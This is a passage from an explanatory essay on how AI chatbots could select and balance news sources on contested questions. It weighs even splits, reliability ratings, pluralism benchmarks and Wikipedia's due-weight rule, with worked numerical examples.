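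Jones complained in 2014 that the newsroom was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). In 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson claimed on BBC radio that temperatures had not risen in the past decade, and Ofcom censured the BBC because the interviewer did not challenge him, according to EcoWatch. The following year the BBC sent its journalists a four-page guide to reporting climate change, which Hickman made public in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (2018). In the guide, the BBC admitted that it got the subject wrong "too often", warned about false balance and said that impartial coverage need not include outright deniers.

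Seven years passed between the review and the guide, so a developer shouldn't expect a general instruction to give views their "due" weight to work by itself. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the BBC's editorial guidelines, in force since September 2025, now put impartiality before accuracy. The change doesn't bring back equal time, but it may matter when an editor thinks impartiality and accuracy conflict.

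### Who counts as a side?

An even split appeals mainly because it needs no judgment of truth, but Entman's description already requires someone to judge which spokespersons are legitimate and which disputes are significant. The sociologist Herbert Gans observed that journalists usually pick the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions and present those as "both sides".

How an issue is divided up also affects which rules broadcasters must follow. The campaign group Good Law Project has taken Ofcom to court over complaints about talk shows on transgender issues. Ofcom's code has special rules for "major" political controversies, and Ofcom decided that the matters in these programmes didn't qualify. Good Law Project's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026), which gives only one party's case, argues that the regulator wrongly broke a major controversy into smaller topics. The filing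 also quotes a June 2025 letter in which Ofcom turned down a request from the channel GB News to confirm that a Supreme Court judgment on equality law had settled that "man", "woman" and "sex" can only refer to biological sex. Ofcom replied that the judgment had settled the meaning of one statute but not the wider debate. If Ofcom had agreed to the request, broadcasters could have treated one side's definitions as fact.

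The problem is worse for questions with more than two positions, because the result depends on how many positions are listed. If twelve sources on immigration are divided equally among people who want less of it, the same amount or more, each position gets four. If "less" is then split into "somewhat less" and "none at all", each position gets three, and the restrictionist share rises from a third to a half even though the debate hasn't changed. Whoever lists the positions therefore has much of the influence that the even split was supposed to remove.

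Auditors often classify articles by the outlet's reputation instead of reading each one. But right-leaning papers publish articles in favor of immigration, often because employers want workers, and left-leaning papers publish articles against it. Suppose a chatbot cites five articles from left-leaning outlets and five from right-leaning ones. If all five from the left and two from the right argue for more immigration, the list is split evenly by outlet but seven to three by argument. Its distance from an even split is 0 by outlet and 0.2 by argument. Classifying each item separately is more accurate, and De Swert's *Where is the balance in the news?* measures the balance of political actors in television news at that level. This takes more work and brings back some of the judgment that made accuracy hard to audit, since an article may argue for both sides or for neither.

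### Facts and values

Defenders of balance can accept nearly all the evidence against it, replying that false balance is a fault on settled facts but not on questions of value. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, a critic of climate coverage, made this distinction in 1998. He wrote that presenting the strongest arguments of both sides with equal weight is "a fundamental check on biased reporting" on political and social issues, but that it causes problems when reporters apply it to science. Koehler's results are consistent with this, since paired comments distorted people's impressions where experts agreed but had little effect where experts were divided.

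The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute defends balance even on climate science. Its *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accuses Boykoff and Boykoff of "making a case for censorship". Boykoff and Boykoff list the institute among the industry lobby groups that influenced US climate policy. The charge doesn't fit their study well, because the stories they rated closest to the science reported both views.

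Under the narrower defence, someone must first sort the facts from the values, so the selector can no longer use an even split to avoid judging what is true. The sorting can also fail partway through an answer, as it did when *Newsnight*'s two politicians drifted from policy to science. And some value positions, such as the view that slavery was not wrong, have so little claim to a hearing that giving them half the sources would be absurd.

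The right split is less obvious when a value question is open but opinion is lopsided. Suppose 80% of the public supports assisted dying and 20% opposes it. Equal space makes sense because a reader who wants to think the matter through needs the best arguments on both sides, and the opponents' arguments don't get worse because fewer people accept them. But equal space may also make the reader think the public is evenly divided, and Koehler's experiments suggest that printing the 80% figure won't entirely prevent this. The answer should still give the figure, preferably before the arguments.

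On a question such as the carbon tax, sources should be split evenly only in the part about values. An auditor who counted a scientific assessment of the cause of warming as a source for the tax's supporters would wrongly conclude that the sourcing was slanted.

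## Should sources be weighted by their accuracy?

The factual parts of a question like the carbon tax need a standard that responds to evidence. Accuracy-weighting weights sources or claims in proportion to how reliable or well supported they are, whichever side they help. If nine sound evaluations find that carbon taxes cut emissions and one weak evaluation finds that they don't, an accuracy-weighted answer relies mostly on the nine.

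Weighting sources by accuracy requires measuring their accuracy first, and checking every claim on every page takes a lot of work. The usual shortcut is a reliability rating, a score for a whole news outlet or website. Rating companies, academics and panels of lay people all produce these ratings.

### How an outlet gets its score

NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018, sells the best-known ratings. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, analysts score each site from 0 to 100 on nine weighted criteria and explain the score in a written report called a Nutrition Label. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports that the company covers more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news, and lists AI providers among the users.

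NewsGuard's score measures more than accuracy. NewsGuard has given 22 of the 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and 25 for disclosure, such as naming owners, editors and authors and labelling advertisements. Disclosure helps readers judge a site, but a site can gain points by adding a page about its staff without making its articles more accurate.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, instead grades outlets' factual reporting from very low to very high and separately places them on a left–right scale. According to the technical appendix to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, Ad Fontes Media also rates both reliability and political bias, using a sample of each outlet's content.

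Expert ratings of news sites are similar, even though the raters could be measuring quite different things. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings and found mostly high correlations between them. The researchers then built a combined list of 11,520 web domains. Because no rater covers every site, they estimated the missing scores from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the scale that captures as much as possible of the variation in the ratings. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, similarly pooled ratings for 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

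A high correlation means that the raters rank outlets in much the same order, but their scores may still differ. If one rater scores every outlet 15 points lower than another, their scores are perfectly correlated, yet a chatbot that excludes outlets scoring below 60 would drop many more if it used the stricter list. The raters could also share a professional or political outlook and so tend to make the same mistakes.

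### Outlets, articles and claims

An outlet's rating summarizes its work over many articles, while a chatbot's answer may rely on a few sentences from one of them. Suppose 98% of the factual claims in an excellent newspaper are correct, and an answer takes 20 claims from it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

So a rule that trusts everything from a highly rated outlet would put an error into about a third of such answers.

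Rating web domains can be even cruder than rating outlets. Science Feedback's list gives the maximum score to all 892 domains it includes from universities in a ranking of the world's top 1,000. That score may be sensible for published research, but it also applies to a student's blog on a university's website. Similarly, a high rating for the CDC's domain would have carried over to the new wording of its altered page on vaccines and autism.

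A ban on low-rated outlets can exclude reliable evidence. A partisan site with a poor record may be the only one to publish the full text of a leaked memo, and the memo may be genuine. The chatbot should look for the original document elsewhere, but if it can't find it, it has to judge the memo separately from the site.

Rating articles directly would avoid some of these mistakes. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported the objection that this would probably be expensive and slow to reach new content. That objection is weaker now that a language model can read an article and compare its claims with other documents in seconds. But the developer would then rely on the model's judgment instead of the raters'. Models have leanings too, as Khan and colleagues found when they swapped outlet labels.

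Single claims are the easiest to check. Researchers at Penn State compared verdicts from four fact-checking organizations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and found that the organizations generally agreed on whether claims were true or false (Fetzer, 2023, *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*). But the claims they checked may not be representative, because fact-checkers have limited time and tend to spend it on claims that many people have seen and that look doubtful.

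A count of failed fact-checks is a poor way to rate outlets because it depends on how much an outlet publishes and how closely fact-checkers watch it. Suppose a large newspaper publishes 100,000 claims a year and 100 are false, while a small website publishes 1,000 and 50 are false. Fact-checkers might catch 20 of the newspaper's errors, because millions of people read it, and only five of the website's. The newspaper would then have four times as many failed checks, even though its error rate is one-fiftieth of the website's.

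Checking every claim also does not guarantee a fair article, because a writer can quote only the accurate figures that suit one side, as in the minimum-wage example. Someone has to compare the article with the wider evidence to see what the writer left out.

### Can lay people rate outlets?

Critics of reliability ratings often object that the raters have political leanings. Journalists and academics in the United States are, on average, to the left of the public, so agreement among several groups of them won't reassure a conservative. One way to test the objection is to ask people from both parties to rate the sources.

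Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, ran two experiments, with 1,010 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 970 from the survey platform Lucid. Participants said how familiar they were with each of 60 news sources and how much they trusted it. The sources included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan websites and sites that published invented stories. The researchers gave both parties equal weight:

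balanced score = ½ × (Democrats' average trust + Republicans' average trust).

Giving each party's trust ratings equal weight keeps the larger party in the sample from dominating the result. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan and fake news sites. The balanced scores correlated at 0.90 with ratings by professional fact-checkers.

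That is strong evidence that lay people can tell an established newspaper from a site that publishes made-up stories, but weaker evidence that they can rank two established newspapers, which a chatbot has to do far more often. When sources fall into groups of very different quality, differences between the groups can produce a high correlation even if raters disagree within each group.

Familiarity with an outlet also affects how much people trust it. MIT News reports that Facebook planned in 2018 to count trust ratings only from people who knew the outlet. Pennycook and Rand found that this would make the ratings much worse, because most people have never heard of the typical fake-news site and distrust it for that reason, while those who know it tend to like it. But the same distrust of unfamiliar outlets would also count against a careful policy newsletter with 3,000 readers.

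Panel members may also rate outlets differently if they know their ratings will decide what a chatbot cites, since partisans would then have a reason to mark down the other side's outlets. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2019) addressed this problem for social media feeds, and Nieman Lab later noted that nobody had yet shown that such ratings could withstand manipulation. Weighting the two parties' ratings equally would limit the damage if both exaggerated to the same degree, but not if only one organized a campaign.

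### Why a neutral rule can give unequal results

Even if the ratings are sound, a rule that weights sources by accuracy and ignores politics will result in fewer citations of one side if that side's outlets are less reliable on average.

The clearest evidence on weighting sources by accuracy comes from research on who gets suspended from social media. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely as pro-Biden users to be suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. They also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy sites. This gap in sharing remained when Mosleh and colleagues used trust ratings from politically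 balanced lay panels, and when they used ratings from Republicans alone. They found similar patterns in other datasets that together covered 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

The Republican-only ratings are the most persuasive part of the study, because liberal raters can't have caused a gap that appears without them. But Republicans may also mark down obscure conservative sites because they don't know them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, got a similar result using Community Notes instead of outlet ratings. In Community Notes, users of X (formerly Twitter) with different views judge whether individual posts are misleading.

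MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, said in a 2024 press release that the higher rate of suspensions among conservatives is not evidence of biased policies. That is correct, but the higher rate isn't evidence of unbiased policies either. Twitter could have treated conservatives more harshly than any difference in what they shared would explain. To find out, a researcher would have to compare suspension rates for liberals and conservatives who had shared equally bad links.

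These studies also measure what people share, whereas a chatbot chooses from what outlets publish. A few unreliable conservative sites with very active readers could explain much of the gap in sharing, and the gap might be much smaller for a chatbot that never retrieves those sites. Unreliable material also appears on the left. *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives* describes research in which liberals exposed to hardline liberal content also saw more misinformation, although the association with conservatism was stronger.

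How unequal the citations become depends heavily on how a developer uses the ratings. Suppose there are as many left-leaning outlets as right-leaning ones. The left-leaning outlets average 70 points out of 100 and the right-leaning ones 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. These numbers are invented, but they show what three simple rules would do:

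| Rule | Left-leaning share of citations | Lean, from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right) |
|---|---|---|
| Cite every outlet in proportion to its score | 54% | −0.08 |
| Cite equally all outlets that score at least 60 | 60% | −0.20 |
| Cite equally only outlets that score at least 90 | 80% | −0.60 |

All three rules ignore politics and use the same ratings. Under the strictest rule, a ten-point difference in average ratings produces four left-leaning citations for every right-leaning one, because a modest gap between two bell curves becomes a large ratio near the top.

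An outlet with 91 points isn't necessarily more accurate than one with 88, so a strict cutoff is hard to defend. So many points go to disclosure that the difference could easily be a missing list of editors. A developer would do better to use the ratings to remove the worst sites and then compare the remaining articles on their evidence, mainly because a chatbot can learn little about a particular article from small differences between ratings. This would probably narrow the political gap as well.

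### Comparing actual citations with predicted ones

An auditor who accepts accuracy as the standard has to estimate how many links each outlet should have got, not just count left-leaning and right-leaning links. The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019) shows how to do this for a search engine. President Trump had accused Google of suppressing conservative voices, and PJ Media, a conservative blog, claimed that liberal sites got 96% of the results for "Trump" on Google's news page.

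The Economist searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018 and collected 175,000 links. It used a browser with no history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, so that earlier searches and a partisan location wouldn't affect the results. It then built a statistical model to predict each site's share of the links for each term. The model used the outlet's popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, its accuracy ratings from fact-checking websites, its Pulitzer prizes, and a YouGov poll of Americans' trust in 37 sources. The comparison comes down to

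excess share = actual share − predicted share.

If Google favored the left, left-leaning outlets would get a larger share of links than the model predicted, and right-leaning outlets a smaller one. *The Economist* found no such pattern. Center-left sites such as the *New York Times* got the most links, but only about as many as predicted. Fox News got more than the modest number predicted for it. Most far-right outlets and the far-left site Daily Kos got few links because they had poor trust scores.

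The results for single terms were less even. The *New York Times* was overrepresented in searches for "Trump", and Fox News got far more links than expected in searches for "crime". *The Economist*'s explanation is that Google favors viral articles, and that left-leaning outlets publish the most incendiary stories about Trump while right-leaning ones publish more gory crime coverage. An average over all 31 terms would hide both deviations, so an auditor should report results by topic.

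The same method would work for a chatbot's citations. If 62% of its citations on tax policy go to left-leaning outlets, and the outlets' accuracy and coverage predict a share of 65%, the excess share is −3 points.

An auditor of accuracy-weighting should drop audience size from The Economist's design. The Economist included it because Google says its results should reflect audience size, but having more readers doesn't make a page better evidence.

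The auditor should also set each factor's weight before looking at the chatbot's citations. If the auditor estimates the weights from those citations, a slant can look normal. Suppose a chatbot gives far too much weight to Pulitzer prizes, and left-leaning papers have won most of them. A model fitted to the chatbot's citations would predict the extra links to prizewinners, so the excess shares would be close to zero.

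The Economist acknowledged two other limits. If fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters are partisan, the predictions will be too. In theory, Google could also give unbiased results only to browsers without a history. An audit of a chatbot should therefore include tests with users of different politics.

### Values, newcomers and old scores

Accuracy can't settle disagreements about values. A magazine may get every figure right and argue that people today owe nothing to people not yet born. Its reliability rating is a good reason to trust its figures, but no reason to accept or reject its moral argument. Weighting moral arguments by outlet ratings would also extend the political gap to those arguments, where nothing justifies it. Under the strictest rule in the table, 80% of the arguments about whether a carbon tax is fair would come from left-leaning outlets, just because right-leaning ones scored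 lower for reporting. Accuracy-weighting should therefore apply only to factual claims, including those that a moral argument depends on.

Established outlets also gain from the standard. The Conversation's *Google News serves conservatives and liberals similar results but favors mainstream media* reports that five national organizations received 49% of the recommendations in one study of Google News: the *New York Times*, CNN, Politico, the *Washington Post* and HuffPost. People tend to see all five as center-left. Google News favored original reporting, but also large staffs, fast responses and many articles. These criteria aren't political, but together they put partisan right-wing commentary sites at a disadvantage.

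Part of this advantage is earned. A newspaper that sends a reporter to read the court file deserves the citation more than a website that rewrites the newspaper's story. Staff size and output don't justify the advantage, because they make an outlet more useful to a news service without making a given article more accurate. A chatbot can reward original reporting directly by tracing a claim to whoever published it first. It should also treat a missing rating as missing information, not a low score.

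Another possible signal, described by Nieman Lab, is whether a site attracts readers from across the political spectrum. The researchers who proposed it combined NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 sites with the browsing histories of 6,890 US residents. An outlet with a small newsroom could do well on this measure, but it would need enough readers to gauge their politics, so the measure wouldn't help the smallest newcomers.

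Ratings also go out of date. A site can change owners and fire its fact-checkers long before a rater reviews it again, and an outlet that has improved may keep its bad score until then. Dating each score and reviewing outlets after a change of ownership would help. Old scores do less harm when a developer uses them only to exclude the worst sites, because few outlets move from one end of the scale to the other in a year.

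### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the argument over whether accuracy ratings are political has reached the courts. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer-protection agency, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor "conservative and independent media". A month later he wrote that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. He became chairman in January 2025, and that May the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records since 2018, including documents about its ratings and methods.

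The FTC presents this as an antitrust matter. Writing for the commission in March 2026, Ferguson explains in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that it was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had unlawfully agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from certain publishers. NewsGuard was one of many organizations that received demands. An agreement among competitors to boycott publishers could break the law even if the ratings behind it were accurate, so this part of the dispute doesn't depend on whether NewsGuard is biased.

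NewsGuard calls the investigation retaliation for its journalism. Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) notes that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. It adds that Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued the company for defamation and lost. The three comparisons are good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't exempt left-leaning outlets from its standards, but NewsGuard chose them, and they don't show how left-leaning and right-leaning outlets compare overall. A gap in average scores wouldn't prove bias either, because the outlets might differ in reliability. A fairer test would be to have a politically balanced panel rate the same articles and see whether NewsGuard scores conservative outlets lower than the panel does.

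The FTC's settlements with advertising agencies matter more for accuracy-weighting than the demand for records does. In September 2025, the FTC attached a condition to the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled in April 2026. Havas later accepted a similar order, which put all of the "Big Six" agencies under such terms, according to the FTC.

In WPP's case, the *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026) counts "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" among political or ideological viewpoints. WPP may not use lists based on such viewpoints, or on journalistic standards set by others, to decide where advertisements go unless an advertiser expressly asks it to. The restriction doesn't protect fraudulent content.

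Under that definition, a judgment that an outlet is unreliable is itself a political viewpoint, so no choice of outlets based on accuracy could be politically neutral. The definition is too broad as a general account of neutrality, because it doesn't distinguish a rater who dislikes an outlet's politics from one who has found that its stories are false. The orders bind advertising agencies, not AI developers, and the federal government separately asks for "truth-seeking" AI. Still, a developer that licenses reliability ratings may wonder whether regulators will treat those ratings the same way.

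NewsGuard sued in February 2026, and the FTC withdrew its demand for records on April 16, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC said the April settlements had removed its need for the records. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made matters worse by keeping agencies from buying its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm. In June 2026, NewsGuard asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse that decision, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). A panel of the court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

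## How many perspectives should the sources cover, and at what length?

Neither splitting sources evenly nor weighting them by accuracy determines how many positions an answer should include. On gun laws, people may want a handgun ban, stricter background checks, better enforcement of existing laws or no restrictions at all. Ten links divided between "for" and "against" could leave out half of these views without the reader noticing.

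*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a response as Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The set of all reasonable answers is the question's window, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

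Unlike an even split, this standard doesn't specify how much space each view gets, so a response could pass with nine paragraphs on one view and one sentence on another. Sorensen and colleagues use a separate term, distributional pluralism, for a model that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of that population opposes a tax, the model opposes it in 30% of its responses. This is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asks once may see only one view.

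The definition of a reasonable answer requires either some evidence or enough popular support, so taken literally it includes the discredited link between vaccines and autism if enough people believe in it. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, for example for safety, and warn that a badly defined window can produce false balance. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, although Koehler's experiments with economists' comments suggest that this won't fully correct a false impression of balance. For factual claims, it would be safer to drop the popularity criterion and include only views with some evidence behind them. Popular support is a better reason to include a view about values.

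### Counting the views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. For each question,

coverage = views represented in the answer / views in the window,

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote short answers to three of 60 questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one view. They counted a view as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

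Participants held six views on gun control. An answer that represented only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts each view in proportion to how many participants hold it, so the same answer would score 0.66.

The models averaged 0.39. DeepSeek V3 did best, and Gemma 3-27B was significantly below average. Covering a single view on each question would have scored 0.17, so a typical model represented two or three views out of about six. The answers of all eight models combined reached only 0.69. The average weighted score was 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.52 that a model would get by always representing only the largest group. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

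The ranking was quite different on the 15 political questions:

| Model | OvertonScore, political questions |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 |

DeepSeek V3 ranked first overall but last on politics, so a general score is a poor guide to how a model handles contested political questions.

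Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared how many views seven of the models covered with how slanted people had judged their answers to be in an earlier study. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. But the researchers plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

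The scores for small groups are also unreliable. Each question had about 60 participants, so the score for a view held by 5% of them depends on about three people. Participants rated the text of the answers, not the sources, and an answer can describe a view fairly without linking to anyone who holds it. An audit of source selection would have to count the views that at least one cited document argues for. The count would have to be repeated for users with different politics, because *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user's belief was revealed.

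### When more views make a worse answer

The coverage formula doesn't penalize length, so adding a view can raise the score but can't lower it, even if the answer runs to 5,000 words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues left the effect of verbosity to future research.

This gap matters more if developers train models to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such training and tests the results on a benchmark of 60 questions from the same two collections. It also modifies the automated judge's prompt to suit answers with several perspectives. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment, the further training and prompting that make a raw language model helpful, already shifts the model towards longer answers that combine what it would otherwise have said in several separate ones.

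One partial remedy is a second score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer,

where a supported view is one that people actually hold or regard as defensible. Suppose the window contains six views. An answer that presents four of them and nothing else has a coverage of 0.67 and a validity of 1. An answer that presents all six plus six that almost nobody holds has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. The second score catches padding with invented views, but not padding with words. Six long essays, one for each view, would get full marks on both.

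An auditor therefore has to measure length separately. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) does something similar for topics, tracking both which themes appear in models' answers and how prominent each one is. The auditor still needs a standard for how prominent each view should be.

### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

The most widely used standard of this kind is Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which each article should cover every significant view found in reliable publications. Editors first decide which sources are reliable, then identify the significant views in them and give each view due weight, meaning space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Opinion polls and the editors' own views don't count toward a view's weight. Weight includes placement, detail and images as well as word count.

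Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, gave a rough test in 2003. A majority view should be easy to support from standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent adherents who are easy to name. The view of an extremely small minority doesn't belong on Wikipedia even if it is true, except perhaps in a side article. This is why the main article on the Earth leaves out modern flat-Earth belief, which has its own page. When reputable sources of similar prominence contradict each other, editors describe both positions, preferably from works that survey the dispute without taking part in it.

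A chatbot has much less space than an encyclopedia, so allocating words strictly by prominence can leave less prominent views with almost none. The table divides a 600-word answer among six views, using invented figures for their prominence in reliable sources. The last column gives each view 50 words, then divides the remaining 300 in proportion to prominence.

| Prominence in reliable sources | Equal space | Proportional space | 50 words each, rest proportional |
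|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 words | 240 words | 170 words |
| 25% | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| 15% | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 6% | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| 4% | 100 | 24 | 62 |

Twenty-four words are enough to name a view but hardly enough to give a reason for it. A minimum of 50 words leaves room for a reason and takes a modest amount of space from the largest view, so it seems the best of the three options for a question about values. However, anyone can gain space for a view by splitting it in two, since each half then gets its own 50 words. Splitting a view gains no space when space is strictly proportional.

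Due weight also reproduces any slant in the list of reliable sources. If a strict cutoff makes that list 80% left-leaning, as in the earlier example, and each outlet argues for its own side, the due-weight target is an 80:20 split, even for moral arguments. An answer with that split has a distance of 0 from due weight and 0.3 from an even split.

Repetition causes another error. If 100 websites reprint one news agency's story, a program that counts pages will count it as 100 separate reports. Wikipedia's editors can spot this and argue about it for weeks on a public discussion page, while a chatbot answers within seconds and has no opposing editor to object.

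### Sanger's proposals and the replies

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger drafted much of its early neutrality policy and left in 2002. In September 2025 he published "Nine Theses" for reforming Wikipedia. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so a policy that depends on both judgments favors some views from the start. He wants Wikipedia to attribute every disputed claim, stop warning editors about false balance and generally give competing views equal space. Even extreme minority positions would keep some space in an article.

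Larry Sanger's complaint about Wikipedia's sources is partly political. HaeB and Bri (2025), in *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"*, a report in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, quote his objection that the site's guide to sources rates Breitbart, the *New York Post* and much of Fox News's reporting as unreliable or worse. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta argues that whoever controls what Wikipedia considers reliable also controls what machines learn, and then what people learn from them.

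Sanger is right that a reliability filter has a standard built into it, but giving views equal space also requires choosing which views to include, and he accepts that Wikipedia can't represent every crank. He also hasn't settled on one rule. *Enable competing articles* proposes several articles on each topic, each declaring its audience, acceptable sources and Overton window. Its sample framework for "strict neutrality" gives minority views proportional rather than equal space.

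His best example is the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. By his account, Wikipedia's editors barred the theory or labelled it a conspiracy theory in the pandemic's first years, even though mainstream scientists were discussing it by 2021. If Wikipedia follows reliable sources, it will be late whenever they are. One editor, replying below the article by HaeB and Bri, defended this, saying that an encyclopedia reports the prevailing view and doesn't guess which minority view will gain ground. That is a fair reason to leave out a theory that lacks support, but not to call it false before the evidence is in.

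Other editors think the policy is sound but people apply it badly. In *Larry Sanger’s Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked*, Lovett says that Sanger confuses three lists of sources, of which only the spam list blocks a website. Lovett has cited Fox News himself, and he agrees that editors should use disfavoured outlets where they are relevant. He expects competing articles to be "a total mess". Another editor noted that Wikipedia already has separate articles on Catholic, Islamic and Hindu views of evolution, but wouldn't give those views equal weight in the main scientific article.

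Wales defends neutrality as sticking to facts. He told an interviewer quoted by DW that an article on Hitler doesn't have to be a rant, because a plain record of what Hitler did is damning enough. That works when the facts support one conclusion. An editor writing about a carbon tax can stick to accurate facts and still have to choose whether to emphasize the emissions it cut or the fuel bills it raised.

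Wikipedia editors banned Sanger indefinitely in 2026 for canvassing, after he drew his followers on X into an internal debate, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Sanger called the ban mob rule. The ban was about his conduct and doesn't affect whether his criticism of the policy is correct.

A chatbot could declare its framework for choosing sources without writing several answers. For example, it could say that it used only peer-reviewed studies for the effects of a tax and party manifestos for the arguments about fairness. Users could also choose a framework themselves.

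### Who speaks for a view?

Each view included needs someone to represent it. In an old version of its neutrality policy, Wikipedia (2009) told editors to make clear who holds each opinion and said it was often best to cite a prominent representative. Prominent people are easy to find, and readers can check what they said. But the most quoted person on an issue may be famous for being outrageous, and search engines will tend to return that person first.

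The most quoted supporter of looser gun laws might be a lobbyist or a senator. The strongest advocate might be a legal scholar with a careful argument about the US Constitution. The most typical supporter might be someone who has never read that argument and keeps a pistol at home because the nearest police station is 40 minutes away.

The right source for a view depends on what the reader wants to know. A survey or an interview with ordinary people who hold the view is the best source for what they believe and why. To judge whether the view is right, the reader needs its strongest advocate, since refuting a weak argument shows very little. The most quoted figure is mainly useful for questions about the political fight, such as who is blocking a bill. Every side should get the same kind of source. A list that cites one side's best scholars and the other side's angriest broadcasters is slanted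 even if both sides get the same number of links.

A strong advocate can still misrepresent the people they speak for. A philosopher may defend lower immigration with an argument about social trust, while most people who want it worry about wages or housing. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a useful check called the "ideological Turing test", in which someone has to state an opponent's position so well that a judge can't tell the writer from a real believer.

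For sources, a tester could show people who hold a view two reading lists that make the case for it, one chosen by the chatbot and one by a committed advocate. If they pick out the advocate's list only about half the time, the chatbot passes. If they do so 80% of the time, something is missing from the chatbot's list or looks wrong to them. The ratings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected are a simpler version of this test, in which holders of each view judged whether an answer represented them. Those ratings also show that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which makes this kind of test difficult.

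This test is narrower than maximum equal approval, which depends on whether opposing groups approve of the whole answer, because here each group judges only its own case. The test doesn't measure accuracy, since people who believe that vaccines cause autism might recognise their case in a list of discredited studies. Passing shows that a chatbot has described a view fairly, but the evidence for the view's factual claims needs a separate check.

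### Eight substitutes for full neutrality

Some researchers think no choice of views or spokesmen could be fully neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that a moderate answer takes a position too, that saying nothing helps whichever side is stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance. They also argue that no one can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the model's makers are hidden. Finally, they describe technical obstacles, including biased training data and the randomness of models' answers.

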